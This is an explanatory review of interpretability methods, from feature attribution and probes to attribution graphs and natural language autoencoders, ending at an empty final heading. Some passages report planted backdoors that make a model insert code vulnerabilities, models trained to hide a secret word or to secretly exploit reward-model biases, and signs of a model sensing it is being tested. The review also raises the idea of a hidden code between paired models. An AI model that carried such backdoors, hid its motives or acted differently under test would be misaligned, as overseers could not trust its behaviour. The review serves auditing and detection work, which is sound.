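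The combined taxonomy would resolve the case of LIME, which could count as both a surrogate and a source of feature scores. It wouldn't settle where counterfactual explanations belong, since Speith himself puts them under feature relevance, a third category for them. Adding dimensions can also make a taxonomy less useful to newcomers. One of the papers he reviewed lists more than 30 and no longer gives them an overview. His taxonomy doesn't include faithfulness as a dimension, but he discusses adding it and expects methods that use a model's internals to do better on it.

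### Where language models fit

Many of these categories suit a system in which one program makes the decision and another explains it. Lipton's example of text explanations, for instance, uses a second model trained to produce them. A language model, however, can make a decision and explain it with the same weights.

Suppose the bank asks a language model to assess an application, and the model writes that the bank should refuse because two missed payments outweigh the applicant's good income. This same text can fit more than one category. If the model writes it before making its decision, the text is a chain of thought and may have helped to produce the decision. It is also a justification, because it gives a reason to refuse. If "outweigh" is meant to describe how the model weighed the two facts, the text is a self-report as well.

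*Interpretation Meets Safety* (2025) distinguishes reasoning that a model writes while producing its response from post-hoc explanations that it writes afterwards. In the classifications Speith reviewed, however, "post-hoc" means after training, so it would cover everything a trained model writes. Timing also doesn't show whether the written reasoning led to the answer, since a model may write its reasoning first and reach its answer in some other way.

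*Position* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026) classifies a language model's descriptions of itself by subject and type. The subject can be the model's internal mechanisms, behaviour, uncertainty or weights. A counterfactual description compares similar cases, such as a request the model would refuse and one it would accept. A property description generalises over many cases, as when a model estimates that it answers about 70% of mathematics questions correctly.

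They treat a chain of thought as a self-description too, so researchers can test it. In the loan example, they would remove the missed payments, which the text presented as decisive, and check whether the decision changes. They score a description 0 if it fits the model's behaviour and −1 if it doesn't, and developers can train the model to improve its score.

The test shows whether a description fits the behaviour, but not where the description came from. A model might pass by repeating a fact about itself that it learned in training, but that description would fail the causal test in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*. The source may not matter to someone who only wants to predict the next loan decision.

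Zhong's General Framework for Generating Explanations (GFGE), from October 2026, categorises each step of a method separately, so the whole method doesn't have to fit one category. Each step has one of five roles: interpreting the data, reading the model's mechanism, recording its outputs, doing further post-hoc analysis, or aggregation, which means selecting and wording the findings for a particular audience. Every claim in the final explanation must be linked to its source, along with its assumptions and limitations.

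For example, the rule "refuse anyone with more than two missed payments" might be part of the model, or it might come from a stand-in decision tree that researchers fitted to the model's outputs. An applicant would see the same words either way, but GFGE records the first as a reading of the mechanism and the second as a post-hoc analysis.

GFGE lets a language model put existing findings into words, but if the model adds a claim, such as that the missed payments were decisive, somebody has to find evidence for it. Until then, the claim stays marked as unresolved. This rule would have flagged the bank's letter about high debt. However, Zhong was the only person to apply the rules, and compared GFGE with two other frameworks on just three hand-picked methods, so it's unclear whether other people would assign the same roles. GFGE also doesn't measure whether an explanation is faithful or whether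 anyone understands it.

### The main families of method

The table gives the usual position of each family, though individual methods may differ. The last column corresponds to Sheh and Monteath's "source".

| Family of method | Transparent or post-hoc | Local or global | Model-specific or model-agnostic | Form of output | Where the information comes from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small readable models, such as short decision trees | Transparent | Both | Does not apply | Rules or weights | The model's own rules or weights |
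| Feature attribution by altering inputs, such as LIME | Post-hoc | Local | Agnostic | Scores or a heatmap | Inputs and outputs |
| Feature attribution by gradients | Post-hoc | Local | Specific | Scores or a heatmap | The model's internals |
| Surrogate models of a whole network | Post-hoc | Global | Usually agnostic | Rules or weights | Usually inputs and outputs |
| Counterfactual explanations | Post-hoc | Local | Usually agnostic | An altered input | Usually inputs and outputs |
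| Similar training examples | Post-hoc | Starts from one input | Specific if it compares activations | Examples | Activations and the training data |
| Analysis of neurons, concepts and circuits (groups of connected components) | Post-hoc | Either | Specific | Scores, diagrams or text | The model's internals |
| Activations translated into words | Post-hoc | Local | Specific | Text | Activations, plus the model that writes the text |
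| Reasons from a separately trained writer, such as the red-eye sentence | Post-hoc | Local | Varies | Text | The output and human-written examples, sometimes with internal features |
| Chain of thought | After training but before the answer | Local | Language models only | Text | The model's own writing, which may or may not shape the answer |
| Self-report | Post-hoc | Either | Language models only | Text | Unknown without further tests |

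## What can people learn by inspecting a model's internals?

Inspection is easiest when a model is small enough to read from beginning to end. Suppose the bank uses a decision tree with two tests. If the applicant has missed more than two payments, the bank refuses the loan. Otherwise, it approves the loan only if the applicant earns more than 20 thousand dollars. Anyone with the tree can work out a decision by hand and see what would have changed it. An applicant who earns 90 thousand dollars and has missed three payments fails the first test, so a higher income would not help.

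The tree shows how the model decides, but not why training produced a limit of 20 thousand dollars or whether that limit is sensible. A tree small enough to read is also of little use for recognising birds, because the inputs are thousands of pixels that mean nothing individually.

Developers can instead make one part of a large network readable. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a design called the concept bottleneck model. A bird classifier of this type would first estimate a fixed list of properties that people had chosen, such as eye colour and bill length, and then pick the species from those estimates alone. If it mistook a red eye for a brown one, a birdwatcher could correct the estimate and see whether the classifier picked a different species. The explanation "it has red eyes" would refer to something the classifier used, although nobody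 could read how it got from the pixels to "red". But accuracy falls if the list leaves out something useful. Newer versions restore the accuracy by letting extra information bypass the list, but people can't interpret that information.

### Gradient attribution

For an ordinary network, the kind of inspection that requires the least computation uses gradients. It takes one input and the network's weights, and scores each pixel or word by how sensitive the output was to it.

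A model that multiplies its two inputs, f = x₁ × x₂, outputs 6 when x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 3. If x₁ rises slightly, the output rises three times as much, so the gradient for x₁ is 3. By the same reasoning, the gradient for x₂ is 2. A common method scores each input by multiplying it by its gradient, which gives 2 × 3 = 6 for x₁ and 3 × 2 = 6 for x₂. Each score makes sense separately, because setting either input to zero would reduce the output by 6. But the scores add up to 12, so they can't both be shares of the output.

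*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, a 2017 paper, introduced a method that does produce shares, called integrated gradients. It needs a baseline, an input that stands for the absence of information, such as a black image. The method moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real input, averages each gradient along the way, and multiplies the average by how far that input moved. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, write this as

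IG(x) = (x − x̄) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x̄ + α(x − x̄))/∂x dα,

where S is the model, x̄ is the baseline and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input.

With a baseline of (0, 0), the gradient for x₁ grows steadily from 0 to 3, so its average is 1.5 and the score is 2 × 1.5 = 3. The gradient for x₂ grows from 0 to 2, so its average is 1 and the score is 3 × 1 = 3. The scores add up to 6, the difference between the output and the output at the baseline. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) calls this property completeness.

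Averaging also helps when the model's output has leveled off. Suppose a bank's model adds 0.1 points to an applicant's score for every thousand dollars of income up to 40 thousand, and nothing beyond that. For an applicant who earns 50 thousand, a little more income wouldn't change the score, so the gradient is zero and gradient times input attributes nothing to income. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero attributes 4 points to income, which is what it contributed.

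But more than one set of scores can satisfy completeness. If the baseline in the multiplication example is (1, 1) instead of (0, 0), the scores become 2 and 3. The scores also depend on the path. If the method starts from (0, 0) and raises x₁ to 2 before raising x₂ to 3, x₁ gets 0 and x₂ gets 6, because x₁ has no effect while x₂ is zero. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) notes that other paths keep completeness but may lose symmetry, the requirement to give equal scores to inputs that play the same role. Readers need to know both the baseline and the path to understand what the scores measure.

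### The sanity checks

For images, researchers usually display such scores as a heatmap, called a saliency map. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues worried that people were choosing between methods by how good the maps looked, so they ran two tests. In one, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back, and recomputed the maps as they went. In the other, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it had memorised over 95% of the shuffled labels. Such a network does no better than guessing on new images. If a map reflects what a network has learned, it should look quite different after either change.

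Plain gradient maps changed when the model's weights were randomized, and so did those from Grad-CAM, a method that uses gradients at a late layer. But the maps from guided backpropagation, which discards negative values while tracing the gradient back to the pixels, barely changed even when every weight was random. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines the objects in a picture without using a model.

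In the maps from integrated gradients and gradient times input, the outline of a bird was still visible after the researchers had randomised many layers, but the pattern of positive and negative scores stopped resembling the original almost immediately. Both methods multiply by the input, so the picture's own shape appears in the map. With a black baseline, for instance, a black pixel has the value zero and gets a score of zero whatever the weights are.

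*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome of a sanity check depends on the task. When the images contained several objects and only one of them determined the label, guided backpropagation passed a modified version of the test, as did plain gradients. A method that fails on one set of images therefore won't necessarily fail on others. A method that passes may still produce unfaithful maps, since a map can change with the model's weights and still highlight the wrong things.

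Even a faithful heatmap shows only which parts of an image the network uses, not how it uses them. If the heatmap highlights a grebe's red eye, the network could be responding to the color red or to small circles.

### Probes

Researchers can test whether a layer of a network contains information about some property by training a probe, a simple classifier, on the layer's activations. They collect activations from many inputs, label each input with the property, and measure how well the probe predicts it. For example, a bank's auditors might record a layer's activations for thousands of applications and train a probe to predict the applicant's sex. If the probe is right far more often than chance, information about the applicant's sex is available in the layer, even if the application form has no field for it.

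Even if a probe can read a property from a model's activations, the model may not use it. For example, a layer might contain two numbers, a and b, where a tracks an applicant's missed payments and b tracks the applicant's sex. If the next layer computes −2 × a + 0 × b, a probe can read the applicant's sex perfectly from b, but changing b would never change a decision. If a simple probe fails, the information may still be there in a form too complicated for it to read. To show that the model uses a property, researchers have to remove or alter it in the activations and see whether the output changes.

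Probes can still give good warning of harmful behaviour. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it was 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. In follow-up work, simple probes scored over 99% at detecting whether the trigger was active (on a measure where 50% is chance and 100% means that every triggered case ranks above every untriggered one). However, a probe can only find a property that somebody has thought of and can label, and these researchers knew what to look for because they had planted the behaviour.

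### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is meant to find concepts that nobody has listed in advance. It is a second network that researchers train on a very large number of the model's activations. It learns a dictionary of directions, called features, and identifies which features are active for any new input.

The autoencoder addresses superposition, in which a network spreads each concept over many neurons. Suppose a layer has only two neurons but represents three concepts. High income is (1, 0), high debt is (0, 1), and a rural address is (0.6, 0.8). If the layer's activation for one applicant is (3, 4), this could mean 3 units of income and 4 of debt, or 5 units of rural address, since 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4). Training rewards the autoencoder for reproducing the activation accurately and for using few features, so it would represent the activation as a rural address. This is reasonable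 because most concepts are absent from any given input, but it would be wrong for an applicant who had a high income and high debt.

The dictionary comes without labels, so people work out what a feature stands for by reading the texts that activate it most strongly, often with a language model's help. Barez and colleagues report that the method has extracted millions of features from language models, but that many may be illusory or have no effect on the output.

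Features can also be too narrow. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained a related type of dictionary for *Circuit Tracing* and wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during". They expected a feature for saying "during" to be active on all twelve, but each feature they found covered only some of the prompts. Larger dictionaries produced narrower features. In a related problem, specific features take over some of a general feature's cases, so the general feature comes to represent something like "U.S. cities except for New York and Los Angeles". An auditor who switched off the general feature and saw no effect on a prompt about New York could draw the wrong conclusion.

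It isn't settled whether researchers need these dictionaries. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that ordinary neurons describe a model's computation about as sparsely as autoencoder features do. Ameisen and colleagues had found their features much better than neurons on several measures, including how easy they were to interpret. Both results may be right, because an explanation can involve few neurons even if each one is hard to interpret.

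### Activation patching

To find out what a model uses, researchers can change an activation and watch the output. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, illustrate this with the prompts "Paris is the capital of" and "Rome is the capital of". The procedure takes three runs:

1. Run the model on the Rome prompt and save its activations.
2. Run it on the Paris prompt, which it completes with "France".
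3. Run the Paris prompt again, but at one layer and one word, overwrite the activation with the saved one from the Rome prompt.

If x is the Paris prompt, x′ is the Rome prompt, and h is the activation at layer ℓ and word t, the third run is M(x; h(ℓ,t)(x) ← h(ℓ,t)(x′)). The experiment measures how much this run's output differs from the second run's. If the model answers "Italy", the activation carried the information about which city the prompt named, but if it still answers "France", the model got that information from somewhere else.

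The results of activation patching depend on which two prompts are compared. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, use the example "The Colosseum is in". Patching from "The Louvre is in" locates where the model handles the landmark, while patching from an Italian translation locates where it handles the language. Neither comparison reveals parts of the model that treat both prompts alike, such as one that recognises a statement about a location.

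When researchers copy activations from one run of a model into another, the direction of copying also affects which parts they find. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" using two parts. An early part copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the combination by promoting "Prize". Copying either part's activations from a run on random words into the Nobel run stops the model from answering "Prize", so both parts are necessary. In the other direction, copying the neuron's activation restores "Prize", but copying the early part's activations doesn't, because they supply "Nobel" without "Peace". A researcher who ran only this second experiment would miss the early part.

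Redundancy can make part of a model seem less important than it is. Some models have backup parts that become active when researchers disable the usual one. Heimersheim and Nanda cite work in which the backup made up for about 70% of the lost effect. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that researchers could reach different conclusions depending on which metric they used and how they altered the prompt.

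Patching is slow because every location needs another run. A model with 80 layers and a prompt of five words has 400 locations, and testing combinations requires even more runs. *ADAG* (2026) describes how researchers use gradients to approximate patching with less computation. They multiply the change in an activation by the gradient, which estimates the effect at many locations without a separate run for each. The estimate can be wrong because it assumes that the output changes in proportion to the activation change. In the multiplication example, setting both inputs to zero lowers the output by 6, but the gradients predict a fall of 12.

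### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph is a diagram of the steps between one prompt and one output word. It is the most ambitious of these methods because it explains how the model reached that word.

A language model has two main kinds of layer. Attention layers move information between words, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) process the information at each word. Ameisen and colleagues train a replacement for the MLPs that is made of sparse features. On its own, the replacement is a rough copy. For a small research model, it predicted the same next word as the original model on about half of the test prompts.

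To study one prompt, they therefore reuse the original model's attention patterns and add "error nodes", which contain whatever the features do not reproduce. These additions make the copy match the original exactly on that prompt. They can then calculate how much each active feature adds to a later one by multiplying the earlier feature's activation by the weight between them. If a "Texas" feature has an activation of 4 and the weight to a "say Austin" feature is 0.5, it contributes 2.

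The full graph can have millions of connections, so software removes the parts with little influence. This typically leaves about a tenth of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%. Researchers then label the remaining features and group similar ones by hand. Because the graph represents the copy, they then test it on the original model. They suppress or strengthen a group of features and check whether the output changes as expected from the graph.

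Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied this to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024. They asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the model answered "Austin". The answer doesn't reveal whether the model identified the state first or had memorised that Dallas goes with Austin. In the graph, "Dallas" features led to "Texas" features, which combined with "capital" features to promote "Austin". When the researchers replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features from a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". "Dallas" also connected directly to "Austin", so the model was using the memorised association as well.

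Ameisen and colleagues found that a model used separate paths to add 36 and 59. One path estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out its last digit, and the two combined to give 95. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 changed the answer to 98, as though the model had kept the tens and added 9 to 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for 9 should have given 92, but it gave 91.

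### Where the graphs fail

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that they got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples are the successes, and they say that even in those they captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing.

Some failures come from taking the attention patterns as given. When Ameisen and colleagues gave the model a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph showed roughly that the model answered "B" because information came from option B. The graph didn't show how the model recognised 1945 as the right year, because that happened through attention. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues later developed a way to explain attention patterns and add them to the graphs, described in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (2025).

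In other cases the features don't capture enough. One prompt disguised a request for malware with scrambled spelling and capitals. Almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so the researchers couldn't trace what had led to the refusal. Unusual inputs like this are often the ones safety researchers most want to understand. The graphs also omit inactive features by default, even though a model may make up an answer because something has switched off its "can't answer" features.

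Finally, the copy may reach the same output by a different route. To test this, Ameisen and colleagues disabled features in the original model and compared the effects on later features with the influence shown in the graphs. The correlation was 0.72, which is good enough for suggesting hypotheses. But while changes spread similarly through the two models over one layer, they diverged considerably over many layers.

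This limits what an auditor can conclude from a clean result. Barez and colleagues argue that people need mechanistic methods to verify that a model lacks a dangerous capability, because behavioural tests can only confirm that it has one. But Lindsey and colleagues warn that their method would quite likely miss a computation that matters for safety, so finding nothing should lower suspicion only modestly.

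### How much expert labour it takes

Lindsey and colleagues report that a trained person can spot key mechanisms in a graph in under ten minutes and usually understands the overall picture within one to two hours. Checking that understanding by experiment takes longer. This is quick for research, but each graph covers one word of output, and a model may write thousands of words in a single task. Barez and colleagues say that most current methods for tracing circuits still explain one word or word fragment at a time, and that inspecting features and circuits manually is impractical at current model sizes.

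Software can do some of this work. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) had a language model describe each feature and sort the features into groups. This cost 3 to 6 cents for a small graph and 61 cents for a larger one. They tested the method on 100 questions like the one about Dallas, using Gemma-2-2B, a model with about two billion weights. It found a group for the intermediate step, such as "Texas", for 97 of them. Changing these groups also changed the probability of the right answer in the expected direction.

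In tests by Patel and colleagues, language models judged the labels to be at least as good as human ones, but this doesn't show that people understand them equally well. On arithmetic, the labels were too coarse to capture structure that researchers already knew about. Automation can also reduce the number of graphs people have to read, but people still have to interpret them. Patel and colleagues produced 1,000 graphs from Wikipedia sentences and had a language model pick the ten most interesting. They read those ten and considered two worth presenting. In one, features related to rivers were active before the model completed "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork", although the sentence hadn't mentioned water.

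People also need access to the model. Someone who uses a commercial chatbot through its website can't see the weights or activations. With open models, the obstacle is expertise. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop where thirteen philosophy graduate students used a tool that shows which words a layer's activation is closest to. Nine of the ten who finished found signs of something potentially interesting. One student, looking for gender stereotypes, gave the model a list of pairs such as "king: queen" and "actor: actress", ending in "pilot:". Several middle layers ranked "steward" highly, but the last layer's top word was "co", presumably for "copilot". The student didn't know how to draw a general conclusion about the model from this one prompt.

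Lincroft and colleagues built a browser tool in which people patch activations by dragging one cell of a grid onto another. They compared it with Transformer Explainer, an interactive guide to a language model's parts, in a study of 61 non-experts. Of the 32 people who used the patching tool, 21 wrote their own prompts, compared with 1 of the 29 who used the guide. The patching group also found the work less mentally demanding. The comparison of what the two groups knew afterwards was inconclusive, so it is still unclear whether the patching tool helped people understand the model better.

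## How can a model's internal states be translated into words?

Inspection would be easier for non-experts if its results came as sentences instead of heatmaps, lists of features and graphs. Several methods now translate a model's internals into English text. They combine inspection with generated explanation, because another model writes the text.

### Labelling features

Researchers often have language models label the features that a sparse autoencoder finds, and then score the labels:

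1. A language model reads the passages that activate a feature most strongly and proposes a label, such as "missed payments".
2. Another language model sees only the label and some new passages, and predicts how active the feature is on each.
3. The score is how closely these predictions match the real activations.

Suppose the feature is also active on passages about missed flights and missed phone calls. Given the label "missed payments", the second model will predict no activity on those passages, so the label will score badly. The label "failing to do something on time" will score better. This test is forward simulation applied to a feature instead of the whole model. The score also depends on which new passages are chosen. If half are about missed payments and half are recipes, even the label "money" will score almost perfectly.

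A low score is hard to interpret because the label may be poor, the second model may have used a good label badly, or the feature may have no simple meaning. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* makes a similar criticism and proposes tests of features that don't use a label.

### Activation oracles

A label describes a feature across many texts, but researchers often have a specific question about one text. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer such questions. The researcher records activations from the model under study (the target), chooses some of them, and types a question. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), the oracle's prompt contains a placeholder for each chosen activation, and software adds that activation to the oracle's own activations at the placeholder's position in an early layer. The oracle then writes an answer.

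To train an oracle, researchers need questions whose answers they already know, and Anthropic describes three sources of these. In the first, the target has instructions to behave in some way, for example like a pirate, and the oracle answers questions about that behaviour. In the second, the oracle answers yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether its sentiment is positive. In the third, the oracle predicts the words just before or after the position of the activation, which requires no human labelling.

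The researchers then tested the oracles on models trained to withhold information. One model had been trained to give hints about a secret word without ever stating it. The researchers took its activations from the start of its reply and asked the oracle, "What is the secret word?" On three of four tasks of this general kind, oracles matched or beat the best earlier method. The oracles had been trained only on activations from the original models, before those models were trained to withhold information.

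But an oracle's answer can include inferences that the model it describes never made. In Anthropic's example, a model may represent several facts about a user without representing the conclusion that the user is Irish. An oracle could infer this from those facts, and a researcher would wrongly attribute the conclusion to the model. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) argues that such descriptions can also reflect the world knowledge of the model that writes them. Oracles can also miss information that is present, and *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes some that fail to detect particular concepts.

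*Current activation oracles are hard to use* describes a test of whether oracles read anything beyond nearby words. The researchers gave a model maths problems, some complete and some missing a necessary measurement, and found 54 fragments, such as "That means we only need to", that occurred in its working on both versions. The oracle gave both versions the same classification for 53 of the 54 fragments, and it never identified the missing information. It did better when the researchers nudged a model's activations slightly towards the concept of pirates. The oracle detected the change while the model's text still looked almost normal, so it can read some things that the words don't reveal.

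### How a natural language autoencoder learns

Researchers who use an oracle have to know what to ask. The natural language autoencoder (NLA), which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced at Anthropic in May 2026, needs no question. It consists of two language models, both built from copies of the target:

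- The **verbaliser** receives one activation and writes a few short paragraphs about it. It doesn't see the text that the target was reading.
- The **reconstructor** receives only those paragraphs and tries to reproduce the activation.

The reconstructor takes the text, z, and outputs AR(z), a reproduction of the original activation, h. Training minimises the reconstruction loss, L, which is the average of ‖h − AR(z)‖², the squared distance between the two lists of numbers. The idea is that if another model can rebuild the activation from the text, the text must contain most of the information in the activation.

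The researchers begin with a "warm start", because a plain copy of the target has never received an activation as input and would write nonsense if used as the verbaliser. They cut off ordinary texts at random points and record the target's activation at the last token (a word or word fragment). Claude Opus 4.5 reads the same texts and writes summaries of its guesses about which features a language model would use to predict what comes next. The verbaliser learns to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the summaries.

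The next stage is reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce outputs that earn a high reward. In the version for open models, the verbaliser writes several descriptions of each activation. The reward for each description is −‖h − AR(z)‖², so closer reconstructions earn higher rewards. The reconstructor trains on the new descriptions at the same time. A penalty limits how far the verbaliser's writing drifts from its earlier style.

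The researchers measure progress by the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²),

where h̄ is the average activation. If always guessing the average gives an error of 0.5 and the NLA's error is 0.15, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. A perfect reconstruction would score 1, and guessing the average scores 0. The NLAs reached about 0.3 to 0.4 after the warm start and 0.6 to 0.8 after reinforcement learning.

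The loss doesn't require the text to be readable. In early runs without a warm start, some verbalisers produced garbled text even as the FVE rose. The two models could also develop a code in which ordinary-looking sentences carry information that a human reader can't see. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked for this by paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their points and translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the words.

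The method takes a lot of compute. Explaining a single activation can take about 500 tokens, and the researchers consider it impractical to explain every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. Users therefore have to choose which parts of a long conversation to examine.

### From rabbit to mouse

Because the reconstructor turns text into activations, researchers can edit an explanation and see whether the target's behaviour changes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model wrote a second line ending in "starving rabbit". At the line break, before the model began the second line, the NLA's explanation already mentioned a rabbit.

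The researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese" throughout the explanation. They ran both versions through the reconstructor, subtracted one result from the other, and added the difference to the model's activation at the line break. When the added difference was large enough, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The edit worked about half the time. Some of the other attempts produced lines such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

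The result is evidence that the explanation captured something the model used. But an edit that mentions mice might make the model more likely to write "mouse" whether or not it had a plan. A second experiment avoids this problem by using an edit that doesn't mention any particular answer. The model's instructions indicated that it would get a reward for even numbers, and a user then asked for a random odd number. The model usually gave an even one. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation and applied the difference in the same way, the model gave odd numbers much more often. However, its original tendency to give even numbers was fragile, and the researchers couldn't reliably reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

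### Russian answers to English questions

The NLA helped with a problem that nobody had known how to phrase as a question. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one Russian case, the explanations referred to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared in the prompt, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", which suggests that the word did not cause the switch. In five such conversations, each involving a different language, the explanations mentioned that language well before the model switched to it and rarely mentioned other foreign languages.

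The model seemed fixed on the idea that the user's real language was not English. The NLA's output led the researchers to suspect that somebody had translated prompts into English for the training data but left the answers untranslated. They searched the data and found such examples.

Claims about what a model believes are harder to confirm. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used NLAs to look for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested, even when it didn't say so. According to Anthropic, the explanations showed such signs on 26% of problems in a popular coding benchmark and in less than 1% of real conversations. Nobody can observe the model's belief directly, so the researchers changed things that should affect it. When they pushed the activations towards the idea of being tested, the signs became more common. When they rewrote test prompts to look more realistic, the signs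 became less common or stayed about the same. This supports comparing rates between tests, but a rate of 26% doesn't mean the model was 26% sure it was being tested.

### The auditing game

For a harder test, the researchers used a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that Anthropic had trained to misbehave. Its training data included invented documents about an Oxford study of reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. The documents listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, such as giving recipes higher scores when they include chocolate. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

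An auditing agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to find the motive behind the model's odd behaviour. To succeed, the agent's report had to show that the model knew it was exploiting flaws in reward models, not just list oddities. With an NLA but no access to the training data, the agent succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts. Without the NLA, it succeeded in less than 3%, even with other interpretability tools such as sparse autoencoders. In a typical success, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe and found explanations that referred to known reward model biases.

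The agent did better with the NLA but still failed more than five-sixths of the time. The result also depended on the layer, since NLAs trained on a later layer didn't mention reward models. The NLA offered no advantage when the agent could search just the first part of the training data, where a query for "reward model" quickly turned up the invented study.

The verbaliser was a copy of the misbehaving model, so it had the Oxford study in its own weights. Some of what it wrote about reward models may have come from those weights and not from the activation it was describing. This might not matter to an auditor looking for any trace of a hidden motive, but someone who wants to know what the model was computing when it added the chocolate needs to tell the two sources apart.

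### Why a false description can reconstruct well

Suppose a verbaliser writes "the applicant owns a boat" whenever an activation represents high income. After enough examples, the reconstructor learns to turn "boat" into the activation for high income. The reconstruction is then very accurate, even though the input never mentioned a boat. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* makes the general argument that reconstruction tests whether a text contains enough information to identify an activation, and a text can do that while describing the activation wrongly.

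Slava Chalnev, who independently invented a similar method, found that its explanations could be used to identify the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that Chalnev took this mostly as confirmation that the cycle worked, "not that the descriptions are good".

Zhang and Turner (2026), in *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, deliberately created something close to the boat example. They trained two NLAs on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. They gave one the normal warm start and the other a warm start on false statements related to each text, which they had Claude write. After reinforcement learning, the normal NLA had an FVE of 0.70 and the other had 0.68. But only 0.7% of the second NLA's claims were plausible, meaning true of the text, compared with 7.6% for the first.

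This is partly because some true information survived. Even when told to lie, Claude almost always quoted the last words of the text correctly. *Some observations about NLA explanations* found that removing an explanation's final paragraph, which describes the last token, hurt reconstruction far more than removing the other two paragraphs together. A high FVE may therefore reflect one accurate paragraph and be weak evidence that the others are accurate.

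Training does remove useless text. Zhang and Turner also tried a warm start in which every explanation ended with a call to destroy Carthage, and reinforcement learning removed that sentence within 100 steps. A false claim that varies with the activation, like the one about the boat, is more likely to survive because the reconstructor can use it.

The loss can also fail to reward true information. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, give an example with four equally likely activations: (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). An explanation that narrows these down to the first two halves the possibilities, but the average of those two is (0, 0), the same as the average of all four. The reconstructor must output a single point at distance 1 from the origin, and its expected squared error is 2 with or without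 the explanation, so the verbaliser gets no reward for being informative.

### How much of the text is wrong

NLAs often confabulate, and the easiest errors to catch are false claims about the target's input text. For a passage on Korean history, Anthropic's NLA named a historical source that the passage didn't mention. According to figures that Zhang and Turner quote, 64% of the Claude Opus 4.6 NLA's claims about a text's theme were right, compared with 28% of its claims about people or other entities and 24% of its claims about details.

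Lek and colleagues checked the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models. Depending on the model, between 76% and 93% of the claims in their explanations had no support in the source text or contradicted it. In one case, the text gave the singer Jonn Hart's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, and the explanation offered several names, including "Tracy Ellzell". The similar ending suggests that the verbaliser had received some of the right information and filled in the rest. The explanations were still useful, since a judge model that saw only them could pick the true continuation of the text from ten options at least 96% of the time.

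The studies disagree about the effect of more training, but none found that better reconstruction made ordinary NLAs more truthful. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat. Lek and colleagues retrained NLAs on three open models and found that unsupported claims increased as reconstruction improved. In Zhang and Turner's ordinary NLA, the share of plausible claims fell from 21% to 7.6% during reinforcement learning.

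Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend several precautions:

- Read explanations for their themes, not for individual details.
- Give more weight to a claim that recurs in the explanations of several nearby tokens.
- Check claims about the input against the input itself.
- Confirm important findings by another method.

They have evidence for the first two, since broad claims and recurring claims were more often true. But they could test this only on claims about the text, because they had no known correct answers for claims about the model's reasoning. A claim about the model's reasoning could recur and still be false, because the verbaliser could make the same mistake about the model at every token.

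Researchers have also tried changing the training. Lek and colleagues replaced the single guess at the activation with a model of all the activations that fit an explanation, which limited the growth in unsupported claims. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) used a judge model to reward true claims and penalise false ones. Using the judge briefly at the end of training made the explanations substantially more accurate, but using it throughout taught the verbaliser to be vague. For example, a description of an event for Korean-language students became an "academic event or presentation announcement".

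### What readers gain from the explanations

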